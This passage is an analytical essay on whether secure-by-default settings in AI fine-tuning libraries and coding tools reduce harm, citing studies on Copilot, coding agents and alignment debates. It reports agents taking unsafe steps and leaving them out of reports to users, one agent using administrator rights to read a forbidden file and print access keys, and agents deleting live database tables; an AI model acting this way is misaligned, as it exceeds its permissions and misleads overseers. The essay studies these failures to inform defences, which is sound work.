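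The risk of false assurance is a good reason to reject a default that is weak or whose documentation overstates what it does, but a poor reason to reject a strong one. This is especially true if the service runs the tests itself, because the tests then don't depend on developers staying worried.

### Much of the harm lies outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that a model can be safe or unsafe by itself. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment. A model that writes "please review this before Friday's deadline" has no access to the attachment, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Someone spreading disinformation can likewise ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context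 afterwards. A homework helper may get the same request from a pupil who wants to understand a proof and from one who wants to hand it in as their own work.

No setting in a post-training library can prevent a harm that depends on facts that never reach the model. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be where the harm happens, such as in scanners that check incoming email. They also think providers can detect misuse more easily by reviewing an account's whole history than by judging one message at a time.

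They think their argument applies mainly to misuse, and less strongly to accidents, bias and models that exploit their reward. They also make exceptions for a few kinds of output, such as sexual images of children, that are harmful however they are used. In a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) accepts that some protections belong in the surrounding system but argues that others belong in the model, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. In their report on a late 2024 meeting where over 45 specialists discussed open models and safety, François and colleagues note a growing view that safety is at least as much a property of systems as of models.

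The failures that a fine-tuning default could address are mostly accidents. A model that praises Nazis when a bored user asks for suggestions would be a problem in almost any product, and its developer never intended that behaviour. A default defence during training is a sensible response to such accidents, but it can do nothing about phishing. It also can't make the hospital's discharge letters safe, because that depends on whether a doctor reads each one before it goes out. Software security has a similar limit, since Rust doesn't stop a programmer from leaving an administrators' page open to everyone. Developers could accurately call a fine-tuning library "safe by default" only in the sense that training with it hadn't made the model worse.

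### The most capable models

A few laboratories train the most capable models with private tools, and their staff know what each setting does. If the worst harms come from those models, a better default in TRL would not prevent them. Logs of data scientists' work also suggest that experts rely on defaults less than beginners do.

But many models come from elsewhere. François and colleagues report that the number of generative models on Hugging Face rose from 160,000 in January 2023 to 1.57 million in November 2024. In a survey by an investment firm, 46% of leaders at large American companies strongly preferred open-source models. Many of those 1.57 million models are probably abandoned experiments, and companies may not use what their leaders say they prefer. Even so, a default that reached a small fraction of these models would affect thousands.

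Experts can benefit from safe defaults too, as Google's engineers did from `SafeHtml`. elspood found it hard to teach most software engineers to think about security, and was content with one or two "champions" per team who did. More of a laboratory's post-training team may be experts, but it also has new staff and deadlines.

Private defaults depend on what the company rewards. elspood found that support from leadership was the best predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects. One company elspood describes threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security defect without fixing it. An outsider can't supply that support by improving a public library. The objection is therefore right about the largest risks, where public defaults can at best offer tested methods that laboratories might copy. It is much weaker for the hospital or the maker of a homework helper.

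### When a coding agent picks the settings

AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so a coding agent is often the one reading a default. Agents have also begun to carry out post-training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. An agent like this could easily be the one deciding whether a training script sets a KL penalty.

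People keep defaults partly because they see them as advice or as the status quo. Neither explanation clearly applies to an AI agent, so the evidence on human habits may not carry over.

**Keeping a default and adding a check.** *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 44 professional developers did two programming tasks, one with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and one without. In the simpler task, they wrote Java code to open an encrypted connection to a server. To be safe, such code must check that a trusted authority issued the server's certificate (its digital identity card) and that the certificate names the server the program meant to reach. Java's standard mechanism made the first check automatically, but the developers had to add the second.

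All 44 programs worked, and 41 kept the automatic check. Two developers without Copilot and one with it replaced the check with code that accepted any certificate. None of the 44 added the check of the server's name. Copilot cut the average time from 26 minutes to 14 but didn't significantly improve security. Although the researchers had told everyone they would assess security, only four developers acknowledged that their connection was insecure.

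With or without AI, developers kept the protection they got automatically and left out the one they had to add, which matches the behavior of the freelancers who stored passwords. However, the researchers had installed the server's certificate on every machine in advance, so the automatic check never interfered with anyone's work. Copilot also ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and a person reviewed its suggestions.

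One developer in the study told Copilot to act as a security expert. Its first answer was code that accepted every certificate, with a note advising the developer to replace that part before real use. Copilot restored the default check only after the developer asked it to look again for security problems. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes another model that wrote insecure code and added a comment that it would be highly insecure in a real application. Both warnings work like a short hardening guide, which leaves the user to make an unsafe product secure. According to the same paper, security researchers spent almost two decades building secure-by-default tools so that security would not depend on developers, and AI-generated code is a move in the opposite direction.

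*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to harmless errors, such as a missing file or a web page that doesn't exist, with no attacker involved. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), the agent planned or took at least one unsafe step of medium or high severity, and about half of these steps were left out of the agents' reports to the user. Among agents based on GPT-5, the researchers counted 95 cases of weakened transport security, which protects data crossing a network, in 624 runs of web tasks. In 406 successful runs without errors, they found only one unsafe step of medium severity and none of high severity.

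Some of the unsafe steps were only planned, and a model did most of the classifying. Some of the agents also had full access to files and commands, so a well-sandboxed agent should do less damage. But greater ability is unlikely to solve the problem. Five of the 13 behaviours, including weakening transport security, became more common with each more capable OpenAI model in the comparison. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer didn't reduce the overall rate of unsafe behaviour.

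One run is particularly troubling for the theory of safe defaults. An agent that lacked permission to read a file searched the computer, discovered that it could use administrator rights, and printed all its environment settings, which included the protected value and the researchers' own OpenAI access key. An accountant locked out of the payroll file would complain to the clerk rather than look for another way in.

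People also remove protections to let agents work faster. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off approval requests because the requests interrupted work. Their machines had credentials for live databases, and two of the agents deleted tables from those databases. The tables were temporary and the developers planned to rebuild them, so nothing was lost. This is one anecdote, but Anthropic's figures on its own users show that the habit is common.

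**Copying what is already there.** Agents that join an existing project read some of its code before writing their own, and *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) recorded what they looked at. They saw the relevant safeguard in only 27 to 36% of runs, but saw an insecure example in 43 to 51% of runs where the project contained one. Only 9% of their searches named a security concept, while 71% named something the program had to handle, such as a file format. Agents that had seen an insecure example produced working but vulnerable code in 61.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for the others.

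That comparison doesn't prove that the example caused the difference, because the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) studies the question directly and reports that new code can be drastically less secure when the existing code is insecure. Each flaw can then serve as an example for the next, so the public projects that fixed their PyTorch loading with `weights_only=False` may have left a line for agents to copy.

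Models also invent functions and settings that don't exist. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), this happens more often with libraries released after a model's training data ends. An agent may therefore fail to turn on a new opt-in protection that wasn't in its training data, whereas a new default works without the agent having to turn it on.

Telling an agent specifically what is required helps more than giving it general instructions. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) had models write login systems. Asking for a "secure and clean" system gave only modest gains over a plain request, but spelling out NIST requirements led to clear improvements. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), naming the weaknesses that the tests would check raised Claude Opus 4.5's share of correct and secure answers from 56.1% to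 68.6%, but nearly a third still failed. When Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to review its earlier code against good security practice, it fixed 13 of 14 problems with the encryption version but added the missing server-name check in only 42% of cases.

Coding agents strengthen the case for protections that need no action and weaken the case for those that depend on a reader's caution. A programmer may hesitate before typing `hazmat`, but nothing here suggests that an agent would. An agent could write an opt-out as easily as any other line, so important protections may need to be ones it can't disable, such as rules set by an administrator. However, none of the studies gave agents two versions of a library that differed only in one default, so they don't isolate the effect of a default.

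### Does security thinking suit machine learning at all?

A deeper disagreement is about the "security mindset", which the security writer Bruce Schneier describes as thinking about how things can be made to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic unless alignment improves greatly, has long urged alignment researchers to adopt it.

elspood supports this from experience. One organisation's website had the same script-injection flaw every year, because its programmers kept adding filters against the latest attack instead of escaping the text they displayed. elspood also asked teams to write three "abuser stories" for every new feature, each describing a way to misuse it. The lesson for alignment is that a system will have every failure that nobody designed it to avoid, so researchers have to imagine failures in advance, before one of them proves fatal.

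elspood doesn't think the tools of software security will transfer easily to AI alignment. One way to end buffer overflows in web applications was to stop programmers from managing memory, and elspood doubts that most research agendas could accept similar limits. elspood also considers alignment far harder than software security, which nobody has solved.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejects the comparison in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He argues that machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a secure system. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss, add together the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs, or double the amount of training data, and the result usually works. In cryptography, adding the salt to a password after hashing it instead of before makes the salt nearly useless.

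Pope also argues that training has no adversary. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. The training process doesn't adapt to defeat a method for giving a model good values, so a method that works 99% of the time is close to a full solution. He accepts that users attack models after release and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but he thinks the aim should be to avoid creating such an AI.

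Pope's first argument is correct about whether a model keeps working, but a model can keep working while becoming less safe. For example, fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals and leave it as useful as before. The tolerance he describes adds to the danger because it lets this damage go unnoticed.

The second argument is stronger, because supervised fine-tuning on an honest customer's data involves no attacker who adapts to the defence. When Microsoft blocked macros, criminals moved to other kinds of file within months. A defence against accidental misalignment may therefore last longer than a defence against attackers. Reinforcement learning is a harder case for Pope, because it can find and exploit a flaw in the reward much as an attacker would, even when no one intends harm. Scale also makes rare failures matter, since a method that works 99% of the time would still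 leave 1,000 customers with a misaligned model if a service applied it to 100,000 fine-tuning jobs.

Some of Pope's allies add that security professionals give credit for a flaw only after someone has demonstrated it, while many predicted alignment failures are still hypothetical. This objection is reasonable for forecasts of how a superhuman AI would behave, but it doesn't apply to lost refusals or emergent misalignment, which researchers have repeatedly produced in models that people use.
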